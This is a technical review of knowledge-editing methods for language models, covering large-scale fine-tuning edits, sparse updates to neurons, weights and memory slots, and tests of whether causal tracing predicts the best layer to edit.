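Yang and colleagues raised the number of zsRE edits in Llama and Qwen from 3,000 to 100,000. Reliability stayed close to perfect and the models retained their capability, but paraphrase generalization declined. They also tested two other fast editors: RLEdit, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes, and UltraEdit, which computes them with linear algebra. Models edited with either method lost capability sharply after 20,000 edits.

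In their rerun, Jeong and colleagues made up to 150,000 zsRE edits in Llama. At 150,000 edits, KLOD's reliability was around 90%, and LocFT-BF's was comparable. LocFT-BF's specificity had fallen from 51% to roughly 30%, while KLOD's was still around 60%.

At 100,000 edits, Llama's down-projection has 587 weights per edit, and each key has 14,336 entries, or about one for every seven edits. Near-perfect reliability shows that the matrix still separates the trained prompts.

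Falling generalization may be an earlier sign of crowding. As edits accumulate, the margin between each correct answer and its alternatives probably shrinks. The trained prompt gets the full effect of its edit, but a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.9 gets only nine-tenths of it, and different interference from other edits, so the paraphrase fails first. If so, the matrix can hold far fewer facts that hold up under paraphrase than memorized prompts.

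However, limited capacity does not explain why full fine-tuning generalized better at 3,000 edits, when the matrix had nearly 20,000 weights per edit. Training more layers may help with paraphrases in another way, perhaps by changing the model at several depths, or full fine-tuning may have made larger changes to the weights. The number of training steps could also have affected the decline at larger scales. Training two or three layers on the same 100,000 edits would help separate these possibilities, because generalization should recover if the matrix had run out of capacity.

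### Larger models

Larger models did not generalize better to paraphrases either. In the runs with 1,000 zsRE edits described earlier, generalization was at least 15 points lower in Qwen2.5-72B than in the 7B model, even though the 72B model's trained matrix is larger. This also counts against limited room in the matrix as the main cause, unless larger models use more of it for what they already know. Settings that suited the 7B model may also have changed the 72B model too little.

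Fine-tuning worked about equally well whether Yang and colleagues copied the layer by number or by relative depth, but the choice made a large difference to RLEdit and UltraEdit. In Qwen2.5-14B, RLEdit's reliability was 8.9% at the same layer numbers as in the 7B model and 30.5% at the same relative depth. UltraEdit's was 12.5% and 34.2%, respectively. Fine-tuning may tolerate a poorly chosen layer so much better because gradient descent can adapt an edit to whatever the later layers do with it.

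## Selecting a sparse subset of weights, neurons or memory slots

Even a single down-projection has far more weights than seem necessary for one fact. Several methods therefore change only part of a matrix. Some select neurons, while others select single weights or slots in a special memory layer. A neuron here means one entry of the key and the column of the down-projection that it multiplies. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, or 458,752 in total.

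According to the earlier first-order estimate, training a random subset until the model learns the fact should do about as much damage as training everything. A selected subset can do less damage if its weights matter for the edit but little for other prompts. Suppose plain gradient descent trains only the columns of a set of neurons $S$, until the output for the edit prompt has moved by one unit. The output for another prompt, with key $k'$, then moves by

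$$\frac{\sum_{j \in S} k_j k'_j}{\sum_{j \in S} k_j^2}$$

In a made-up matrix with four neurons, the activations are 4, 2, 2 and 1 on the edit prompt, 4, 2, 1 and 1 on a paraphrase, and 4, 0, 1 and 1 on a neighbor.

| Neurons trained | Relative effect of one step on the edit prompt | Shift at the paraphrase | Shift at the neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 25 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Only the first | 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
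| Only the second | 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Only the third | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first neuron is the most active, so training it changes the answer fastest, but the edit also carries over fully to the neighbor. The second neuron is the best choice because it responds to both wordings of the edited fact and not to the neighbor. Finding this out requires more than the edit prompt, but most of the rules below use little else.

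### Neurons that contribute to the answer

Knowledge neurons, a method from 2021 for BERT, was an early attempt to find the neurons behind a particular answer. It raises one neuron's activation from zero to its actual value $a_i$ and adds up the gradient of the correct answer's probability $p$ along the way:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial p(\alpha a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

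This equals the amount by which the answer's probability would fall if neuron $i$ had an activation of zero and all other neurons kept theirs. The method keeps neurons that score highly across several wordings of the same fact, which helps remove those that respond to particular words. It then edits the fact without training, by subtracting a vector for the old answer from each selected neuron's output weights and adding one for the new answer.

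The original experiments included random neurons as a control, and changing those almost never produced the new answer. This is weaker evidence for localization than it seems, because a random neuron is often barely active on the prompt. Changing its output weights therefore hardly affects the answer, wherever the model stores the fact. Random neurons with activations similar to those of the selected neurons would make a fairer control.

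FiNE, the method in *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), also scores each neuron by its contribution to the answer and edits only the highest-scoring ones. Unlike the 2021 method, it trains the selected output weights by gradient descent. On WikiData-recent, a dataset of recently changed facts, reliability was at least 99.7% in three models. This result is weak evidence for the selection rule, since Yang and colleagues found in their sweep that nearly any location can learn an edit.

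A related method, *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), leaves the model's own weights unchanged. It uses a transcoder, a separate network that imitates an MLP module with a larger number of features, few of them active at once. *SCAN* estimates each feature's influence by multiplying its activation by a gradient, then traces that influence through the layers to the old answer. To make an edit, it trains the output vectors of the important features and adds the resulting difference to the running representation.

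A model edited with SCAN keeps its scores on MMLU and GSM8K through 3,000 edits, but sparsity may not be the main reason. SCAN adds a correction only when the features behind a new prompt overlap enough with those saved for an edit. This check could protect unrelated prompts even if each correction involved many features.

### The most active neurons

NSE, from *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, ranks the neurons in an MLP by their activation on the edit and selects the most active ones until they account for a set share of the total activation. It then calculates new weights for these neurons in closed form. On Llama 3, it scored about 30% higher on average than other editors in a test of 2,000 edits made in batches of 100. The test compared whole methods, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing active neurons.

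In the toy case, choosing by activation selects the first neuron, where an edit harms the neighbor most. This risk is probably smaller in a closed-form editor than in ordinary fine-tuning, because the $C^{-1}$ term in formulas like ROME's corrects for it.

Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, remove the shared part of a key directly. They collected the keys of 10,000 subjects and found the directions that accounted for most of the keys' combined size. They treat these directions as features that many subjects share, such as being a proper noun, and subtract them from the key before calculating an edit. What remains should be more specific to the subject. This restricts the edit to a subspace, which can involve all the neurons in the layer, rather than to a list of neurons. They report that the directions they keep matter more for editing than those they discard.

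### Pruning an update

RECT, from *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), starts with a complete closed-form update and removes most of it. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the proposed change to weight $W_{ij}$, RECT ranks the weights by

$$\left|\frac{\Delta_{ij}}{W_{ij}}\right|$$

RECT scores each weight by the size of its change divided by its original size, then applies the change only to the highest-scoring share of weights and leaves the other weights as they were. This ratio favors weights that start near zero. Changing a weight from 0.001 to 0.002 scores 1, while changing one from 0.1 to 0.11 scores only 0.1, even though the second change is ten times as large and usually affects the output more. RECT does no further training after pruning, so the remaining changes aren't adjusted to compensate for those it removed.

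Two tests of RECT had very different results. When Yang and colleagues used it for 3,000 edits, reliability was below 2% in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, and capability fell to about the level of guessing in all nine. In *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 edits in a single batch, and RECT performed almost the same as MEMIT. On CounterFact, its reliability was within 0.3 points of MEMIT's in both GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B. The largest gap on zsRE was 4 points, in MEMIT's favor. RECT changed the models' answers to other prompts about as much as MEMIT did.

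The single batch may explain the better result, because pruning errors can build up over many separate updates. But the two tests also differed in models, number of edits and scoring. Neither suggests that pruning the update protects a model much. In Chen's test, the discarded changes may have been too small to matter.

### Sparsity learned during training

LoRA, the common method that AdaLoRA builds on, updates a weight matrix by adding a low-rank product $BA$ of a tall matrix and a wide one. These two matrices have few trainable parameters, but their product usually changes every weight in the original matrix. *RoseLoRA* (2024) tries to make the product sparse as well.

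RoseLoRA limits the nonzero entries in each column of $B$ and each row of $A$ separately, so that their product, which is added to the weights, is sparse. Putting many zeros in $B$ and $A$ without these separate limits doesn't ensure this. For example, if $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, and only the first column of $B$ and the first row of $A$ are nonzero, seven-eighths of each matrix is zero, but the product can still change every weight. If instead 5% of the entries in each column and row are nonzero, each of the eight column-row pairs changes at most 0.25% of the weights, so the product changes at most 2%. Gradient descent sets the values of the entries, and RoseLoRA keeps those it ranks as most important.

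In Yang and colleagues' test of 1,000 zsRE edits, RoseLoRA preserved the models but barely taught them anything:

| Model | Reliability, one edit at a time | Reliability, in epochs | Capability before editing | Capability after epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 1.0% | 57.3 | 57.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.2% | 4.1% | 44.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 58.5 | 58.6 |

On CounterFact, reliability never rose above 0.8%. The capability scores therefore don't show that the method can edit facts without harming other abilities, since a model that has learned almost none of the edits is likely to change little elsewhere. Changing the training order made AdaLoRA reliable, but RoseLoRA remained unreliable.

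Yang and colleagues conclude that RoseLoRA restricts the trainable weights too much. This is plausible, but too little training could give the same result, because under Adam a smaller set of weights shifts the output less in the same number of steps. Yang and colleagues also kept most of the published settings, which may not suit 1,000 edits. Running RoseLoRA at several sparsity levels, each with its own learning rate, would show whether the selected weights are too few to store the facts or don't change enough during training.

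*RoseLoRA* itself reports much better results. According to the paper, the method matches or outperforms LoRA while changing far fewer weights, and it beats other methods on both general fine-tuning and knowledge editing. These results don't necessarily contradict Yang's. A sparse update may work for one fact but fail for a thousand, and the examples in a general task have a lot in common, unlike a list of unrelated facts. Success on a single fact or a general task would therefore be weak evidence that a method can store many edits.

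*Capacity Allocation at the Source* instead applies sparsity to the desired change in an MLP's output, which MEMIT computes in its first stage. Chen and colleagues add a penalty to this stage that is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the change's entries, which pushes the less useful entries toward zero. MEMIT then calculates the weight update in closed form, as usual.

The connection to sparse weights is indirect. The update for one edit is $\Delta = r v^{\top}$, where $v$ depends on the keys. If an entry of $r$ is exactly zero, the corresponding row of the matrix doesn't change. In practice, many entries are only close to zero, so the update is concentrated in some rows but may still change every row.

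In Qwen2.5-7B, after 2,000 CounterFact edits, the penalty raised reliability from 92.3% to 99.9% and paraphrase generalization from 70.4% to 71.7%. The model's top prediction on specificity prompts stayed the same 70.0% of the time, compared with 41.9% for ordinary MEMIT.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to less overlap between edits. For two edits $a$ and $b$, the overlap between their updates is $(r_a \cdot r_b)(v_a \cdot v_b)$, and the penalty roughly halved the average size of $r_a \cdot r_b$. But for a neighbor with key $k'$, edit $a$ shifts the output by $r_a(v_a \cdot k')$. Making $r_a$ sparse shortens that shift only if it also makes $r_a$ shorter, so some of the improvement in specificity may come from smaller changes rather than sparser ones. Chen and colleagues argue against this explanation because strengthening MEMIT's existing penalty on the length of $r$ hurt performance.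 Keeping a random set of entries, with the same number of entries and total length as the selected set, would test the role of selection more directly.

### Memory slots that ordinary text rarely uses

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model whose design makes sparse training easier. They pretrained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer in place of one MLP module, in layer 12 of 22. The memory has one million slots. Each slot has an address, which the model uses to find it, and a value vector with 1,024 entries. (The paper's term for the addresses is "keys", but they are weights, unlike the keys in the rest of this report's formulas.)

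The layer processes a token in four steps:

1. It computes a query vector from the token's running representation.
2. It finds the 32 slots whose addresses best match the query. Four heads each do this with their own query.
3. It turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the slots' value vectors.
4. It multiplies the average by a gate that depends on the input, and projects the result back into the running representation.

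The weights from step 3 serve as a key in the earlier formulas, but this key has a million entries, at most 128 of which are nonzero for any token. If two tokens share no slots, their keys are at right angles, so training the values for one doesn't directly change the memory's output for the other.

Some slots, however, help with grammar or other general tasks, and almost any text uses them. Training those would affect many prompts. Lin and colleagues therefore rank slots with TF-IDF, a formula from document search that gives a high score to words that are common in one document but rare elsewhere. For slot $i$ the score is

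$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch reads slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, and $n_i$ is the number of background batches that read the slot at least once. The background batches are 1,000 random batches of pretraining text.

Suppose the current batch reads one slot 100 times and another 20 times. If 500 background batches also read the first slot but only nine read the second, the second ranks higher, because it scores 20 × 4.6 = 92 and the first scores 100 × 0.69 = 69. A slot that every background batch reads scores zero, no matter how often the current batch reads it.

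At each training step, Lin and colleagues count how often each slot is read, rank the slots and train the values of the top $t$ by gradient descent. The model can still read every slot, but all other weights stay frozen for that step. In the main experiment, $t$ was 500, so each step trained 512,000 weights, or about 0.05% of the value table. The selection changes with each batch, so a thousand steps could train up to half of the slots.

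### Learning a thousand facts in sequence

For the single-fact experiment, Lin and colleagues rewrote 1,000 TriviaQA questions as statements. The model learned one fact at a time, in batches of 64 paraphrases of the same statement. The test used the original questions, so good results required more than memorizing the training text. Because the facts were true and the model already knew some of them, the experiment tested adding knowledge rather than replacing one answer with another.

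One measure of forgetting was F1 on NaturalQuestions, which scores the overlap in words between the model's answers and the correct ones. For about the same amount of learning, F1 fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the measure was the loss on correct solutions rather than accuracy, and it also rose much more with full fine-tuning and LoRA than with sparse memory fine-tuning.

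The choice of optimizer complicates this comparison. Sparse memory fine-tuning used plain gradient descent (SGD), while the other two used AdamW, a variant of Adam. According to the paper, the sparse method also forgot less when all three used AdamW. Lin and colleagues give exact results for the other methods with SGD as well:

| Method, with SGD | Learning rate | TriviaQA F1 | NaturalQuestions F1 | GSM8K loss |
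|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |

The first row shows almost no learning or forgetting, so it is close to the starting point. Both increase with the learning rate. Sparse memory fine-tuning reached an F1 above 0.7 on TriviaQA with a GSM8K loss below 1.5. Neither of the other methods came near this combination with SGD.

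Lin and colleagues also varied the learning rate for all three methods, the size of the LoRA additions and the number of trainable slots. For a given amount of learning on TriviaQA, the sparse method preserved more accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. This is better evidence for sparse training than a comparison at one setting would be.

But the training order probably made the other methods look worse. Each batch contained only one fact, similar to the one-at-a-time procedure that caused so much forgetting in Yang's experiments. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues trained on 1,824 short Wikipedia passages, with varied synthetic rewrites of each, and raised $t$ to 10,000. Full fine-tuning and LoRA learned as much as the sparse method this time, but still forgot more. Shuffling the passages and training in epochs might have narrowed the gap further.

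The memory layer doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. Fully fine-tuning the memory model raised its GSM8K loss to 3.87. Training every slot that a batch read also caused more forgetting than training only the top-ranked slots, although both methods led to similar learning on TriviaQA.

Lin and colleagues also tried selecting the same number of slots only by how often the current batch read them, ignoring the background text. With 500 slots, the model learned about as much as it did with TF-IDF but forgot more. With 50 slots, it also learned less. Neither the number of trainable weights nor their depth can explain the difference, since both methods trained the same number of slots and all the slots are in one layer. The gain from TF-IDF seems to come from avoiding slots that other text uses, just as the second neuron was the best choice in the toy case.

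The choice of background text also affects forgetting. Ranking slots against TriviaQA itself caused much more forgetting than ranking them against ordinary text, because it did not protect slots used for other kinds of text. Using NaturalQuestions as the background worked about as well as using pretraining text.

These results don't establish that the selected slots stored the facts before training. Lin and colleagues looked for the slots shared by every paraphrase of a fact and its test question, and typically found 100 to 500. For the fact that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna, there were 169, but training 25 slots was enough to produce the right answer. The trained slots often matched the shared ones, especially near the ends of names. This overlap helps explain how the edit carries over to a new wording, since the model must read at least one trained slot when it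 processes the question, but it doesn't show where an old answer was stored.

Lin and colleagues did not test randomly chosen slots. It would be better to draw 500 at random from the slots that the batch reads than from the whole memory, because a slot that the batch never reads gets no gradient. If the first-order estimate is right, training these 500 should cause about as much forgetting as training all the slots that the batch reads, once both runs have learned the same amount.

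### Adding memory to an existing model

Most models have no memory layers. A group at the University of Michigan tried adding them to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model than those in most editing studies. In the first of two papers, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three MLP modules with memory layers. They trained these layers on general instructions to repair the damage caused by the replacement, then used sparse training to teach the model 1,000 TriviaQA examples.

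The sparse version learned quickly, while full fine-tuning learned comparatively little and raised the loss on GSM8K. Full fine-tuning learned so little that its settings were probably poor. The paper is also inconsistent about some details, giving both 10,000 and 20,000 as the number of repair examples, so its results deserve little weight.

Goyal and colleagues also introduced a new selection rule, based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If $p(i)$ is slot $i$'s share of reads in the current batch and $q(i)$ is its share in background text, its score is

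$$p(i)\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

The KL rule and TF-IDF both favor slots that the batch uses unusually often. But TF-IDF scores a slot zero if it appears in every background batch, while the KL rule can still select that slot if the current batch uses it much more than usual. In this first paper, TF-IDF preserved NaturalQuestions better after training on TriviaQA, and the KL rule worked better after training on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions.

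Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in the second paper, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They trained on 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a multiple-choice medical exam. They tested one design that replaced three MLP modules with memory and another that kept the modules and added memory alongside them. In some runs, training could also adjust how strongly the added memory affected the model. They measured forgetting by accuracy on TriviaQA and perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower perplexity is better).

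| Method | MedMCQA accuracy | Wikipedia perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
| Memory replaces MLPs, KL | 35.4% | 16.58 | 17.9% |
| Memory replaces MLPs, TF-IDF | 35.5% | 16.50 | 20.7% |
| Added memory, KL | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
| Added memory, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.77 | 25.5% |
| Added memory with adjustable strength, KL | 37.8% | 13.14 | 22.3% |
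| Added memory with adjustable strength, TF-IDF | 36.9% | 13.46 | 24.5% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.47 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.91 | 16.3% |

Added memory caused far less forgetting than LoRA or full fine-tuning, but it taught the model less. The version Gupta and colleagues highlight, which uses the KL rule, gained 2.5 points on the exam, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. The TF-IDF version with the least forgetting learned almost nothing. Replacing the MLP modules with memory did badly on all three measures, presumably because the new memory couldn't recover everything the old modules did.

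Sparse training might not forget less than LoRA if it learned as much. The sparse run that learned the most scored 37.8% on the exam and had already lost 3.3 points on TriviaQA. LoRA was tested at only one learning rate, and stopping it earlier might have given the same small gain with less forgetting. Gupta and colleagues describe the work as in progress and acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of sparse updates from that of the general training that came first. That training may be why perplexity fell below its original value in some runs.

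The sparse method trained at most 1.38 million weights in any one step, compared with about 9 million for LoRA, but it could change about 44 million over the whole run because different batches selected different slots. It still forgot less than LoRA. This result fits better with an explanation based on which text uses the weights than with one based on the total number of weights.

Neither selection rule was clearly better. With adjustable strength, KL scored 0.9 points higher than the other rule on the exam and 2.2 points lower on TriviaQA. Gupta and colleagues suggest that KL keeps selecting the same heavily used slots, some of which may hold factual knowledge. But the difference on TriviaQA is little more than the variation between runs, and the better exam result could mean only that KL trained the model harder. Neither paper tested randomly selected slots.

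### Choosing weights at random

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroAda*, compared selection rules with random choice. Their method trains a few input weights for every neuron, counting each row of a weight matrix as a neuron. It freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to each selected one. The resulting model is the same as if training had changed the selected weights directly, but the method needs much less computer memory than a mask (up to 60% less in Llama-3-8B) because the software doesn't store gradients for the frozen weights.

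One study compared four ways of choosing which input weights to train for each neuron: the largest, the smallest, those with the largest gradients, and a random selection. Each method trained the same number of weights, and the learning rate was tuned each time. The study trained LLaMA-7B on commonsense questions and on GSM8K, using several budgets between 0.02% and 10% of the model's weights.

The rule for choosing weights made little difference. Averaged over the budgets, the four rules scored between 77.7% and 79.2% on commonsense questions and between 35.9% and 36.5% on GSM8K. Choosing the largest weights scored highest most often, but only by a small margin. How widely the trainable weights were spread mattered more, since performance improved as a larger share of the neurons had at least one trainable weight.

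Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the four rules is well controlled, because every rule selects weights from the same layers, modules and neurons. But it concerns general task training, in which thousands of examples teach a shared skill, and it measures only how well the model learns the task, not how much it forgets. Sparse sets that work equally well for learning may still cause different amounts of forgetting. In Lin and colleagues' test with 500 slots, changing the selection rule also made little difference to learning, but it did affect forgetting.

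## Tests of whether a fact's stored location predicts the best layer to train

Many editing methods that change a single matrix choose its layer by causal tracing. Like the localization explanation, this assumes that the layer where a model stores a fact is a good place to change it. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption by tracing individual facts, editing each one at several layers, and checking whether edits worked better at the layers where tracing had located the fact. Two of their four editing methods were forms of restricted fine-tuning.

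### How causal tracing works

Meng and colleagues run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is Seattle.

1. In the clean run, they give the model the ordinary prompt and save its internal state at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so Seattle becomes less probable.
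3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but replace the state at one token and one layer with the saved clean state. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

The effect of a state is the amount of probability that restoring it recovers:

$$\text{indirect effect} = p_{restored}(\text{Seattle}) - p_{corrupted}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at the subject's last token, about a third of the way up the model, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs, they recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. When they held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, restoring the lowest layers had little effect, which suggests that the model needs the MLP modules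 above those layers to retrieve the fact.

Tracing tests hidden states rather than weights. A large effect at layer 10 means that the state there carries enough information for the model to output "Seattle", but lower layers may have supplied that information. Restoring only MLP outputs partly solves this problem, because an MLP can also pass on information that an earlier layer retrieved.

Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time and measured the effect as a fraction of the lost probability:

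$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{restored} - p_{corrupted}}{p_{clean} - p_{corrupted}}$$

In one example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring five layers brought it back to 46.2%, the tracing effect would be 0.5. Each layer's score was the largest effect across all tokens.

The number of layers restored together affects where a fact seems to be stored. When ten layers are restored instead of five, the effect peaks near the bottom or top of the model for fewer facts, mainly because groups there are cut short and contain fewer layers.

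### Tracing and the success of fine-tuning

Hase and colleagues used GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion weights. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that the model already completed correctly, because tracing can only locate facts the model knows. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 0 to 2 or 15 to 19, outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit in this model (3 to 8).

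They edited each fact separately at nine layers, from layer 0 to layer 27. They fine-tuned with Adam and clamped the weight changes, as in FT-L, training either one layer or five adjacent ones. Training five layers can cover exactly the layers that tracing restores.

They then fitted regressions that predict an edit's score and compared their values of $R^2$, the share of the variance in scores that the predictions account for:

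$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of edit $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted score and $\bar{y}$ is the average of all scores. If the layer is the regression's only input, its best prediction is the average score at that layer. Suppose two edits at one layer score 1.0 and 0.8, and two at another score 0.6 and 0.4. The squared distances from the overall average of 0.7 add up to 0.20, and those from the layer averages of 0.9 and 0.5 add up to 0.04. The layer therefore explains $1 - 0.04/0.20$, or 80%, of the variance.

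Adding the tracing effect tests the localization explanation. If an edit works best where the model stores the fact, tracing should help predict which facts do well at a given layer, and $R^2$ should rise. For fine-tuning, it hardly did:

| Score | One layer trained: explained by layer | Added by tracing | Five layers trained: explained by layer | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite (reliability) | 75.6% | 0.2 points | 77.5% | 0.2 points |
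| Paraphrase | 6.1% | 0.2 points | 3.6% | 0.1 points |
| Neighborhood (specificity) | 0.5% | 0.2 points | 1.4% | 0.1 points |

In one-layer fine-tuning, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variance in rewrite scores, and tracing results explained less than 1% of the rest. The additional variance that tracing explained in paraphrase and neighborhood scores was too small to distinguish from zero.

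Tracing alone explained 6.2% of the variance in rewrite scores, but it explained almost no additional variance once the regression included the layer. Tracing therefore captured some average differences between layers but barely predicted which layer worked best for a particular fact.

The closed-form editors gave the same result, with tracing adding 0.1 points for both ROME and MEMIT. For edits at layer 5, ROME's default in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found no useful link between localization and edit success when they repeated the ROME analysis on zsRE, or when they used a different localization method that sets clean states to zero instead of restoring them in a corrupted run.

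### What the layer does and does not explain

These figures can be high even when most layers work about equally well. For ROME, the layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, yet the average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of that 94.7% must come from edits failing at the last layer. The 75.6% for fine-tuning could also reflect one or two bad layers rather than a steady change with depth.

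The clamp on weight changes may have exaggerated the differences between layers. Hase and colleagues tuned it on 100 facts at layer 5 and used the same setting for all other layers, some of which may have needed larger changes to learn the new answer. In Yang and colleagues' later sweep, the model learned the edits at nearly every location. The clamp is less of a problem for the tracing result, because all facts edited at a given layer had the same limit.

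The low $R^2$ for paraphrases, 6.1%, is compatible with the large average differences in generalization that Yang and colleagues found, because individual results vary so much within each layer. Suppose half of all edits were at layers where 20% of paraphrases succeed, and half at layers where 50% do. This 30-point gap would explain only about 10% of the variance.

The neighborhood score has a different weakness, because it compares only the probability of the new answer before and after the edit. If an edit placing Gazi University in Glasgow also made the model place TRT Haber in Istanbul instead of Ankara, the score would stay high as long as Glasgow remained an unlikely answer for TRT Haber.

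### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Replacing a fact may be the wrong task for this test, because the new answer could come from anywhere in the model. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other tasks, some of which are much closer to tracing. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the true answer is Spain.

| Task | Goal of training | One layer: explained by layer | Added by tracing | Five layers: explained by layer | Added by tracing |
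|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer Sweden | 75.6% | 0.2 | 77.5% | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the model gave in the corrupted run | 6.7% | 0.0 | 75.1% | 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | Make Spain less probable | 64.3% | 0.3 | 69.8% | 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | Make Spain more probable | 38.3% | 1.0 | 42.4% | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Answer Spain although the subject is corrupted by noise | 69.7% | 2.7 | 63.4% | 3.2 |

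Tracing hardly helped predict where fact erasure worked. This is particularly hard to reconcile with the localization explanation, because the weights that store "Spain" should be the natural ones to change if the goal is only to stop the model from outputting it. A possible reason tracing helped so little is that another layer can suppress "Spain" after the model has retrieved it.

Tracing was most useful for fact forcing, where it added about 3 percentage points of explained variance, or about 9% of the variance that the layer left unexplained. Fact forcing has little practical use, but like tracing, it starts from a corrupted subject and involves restoring the true answer. Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the corrupted input, because changing only the target answer, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, made little difference in the other tasks.

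Fact amplification was also a small exception to the general pattern. When Hase and colleagues trained one layer and scored paraphrases, the choice of layer alone explained 0.5% of the variance in paraphrase scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 2.2%.

### Could diffuse storage or noisy tracing hide a connection?

If a model spreads each fact over many layers, an edit to any of them might reach part of the fact, and no single layer would be best. To check this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects, for which at most three other layers had at least half the peak layer's effect. Tracing still added only 0.2 points when predicting ROME's rewrite scores, and the largest gain for any task and method was again 3.2 points, for fact forcing with fine-tuning.

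The subset makes diffuse storage a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Seventy-four facts is a small sample, and restoring five layers at once gives only an approximate location, even for a well-localized fact.

Another possibility is that tracing measures the location badly. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, traced the same facts in GPT-2 XL with different wordings. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the peak was at layer 16 with one wording, 12 with another and 20 with a third. For the Space Needle, the peak moved from layer 18 to layer 14. Benz and colleagues do not consider these few hand-picked examples conclusive, and the peaks did tend to fall in the same general region.

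Random errors in the tracing scores would make tracing look less useful than it is, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. In a simple model where such errors make up half of the variation in the scores, the true contribution would be about twice the measured one, which is still only 0.4 points for one-layer fine-tuning. Errors could hide a strong connection only if they made up nearly all of the variation, and scores that noisy would be useless for choosing a layer.

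A different localization method could predict the best layer better, because Hase and colleagues tested only methods that restore or delete the states of whole layers. They also edited only MLP weights, and they used two models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, with short English questions and statements that had factual answers. They caution against extending the result to larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

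### Damage to the subject's other properties

The best layer also depends on which side effects an editor wants to avoid. An edit that changes Gazi University's location to Glasgow should not stop the model from treating it as a university. Before each edit, Hase and colleagues had the model write five continuations of a prompt such as "Gazi University is a". Afterward, they measured how much less probable those texts had become under the edited model, using the increase in perplexity.

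Edits to later layers generally did less damage by this measure, but earlier layers tended to do better on most of the other scores. When Hase and colleagues averaged all the scores, the differences between layers shrank and the best region moved slightly toward the middle of the model.

In early layers, the key at the subject's last token probably depends mostly on the subject's name, which may be why edits to those layers also affect other facts about the subject.

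This result makes the early layers look less attractive than their paraphrase scores suggest. The CounterFact neighborhood score would not detect the damage because it is measured on other subjects. General benchmarks probably wouldn't either, since they contain few questions about the edited subjects.

### Why an edit can work away from the stored fact

Tracing estimates where the running representation carries information about a fact. Hase and colleagues conclude that this is a different question from where a change to the weights will best alter the answer, and that a successful edit at some layer is therefore not additional evidence that the model stored the original fact there.

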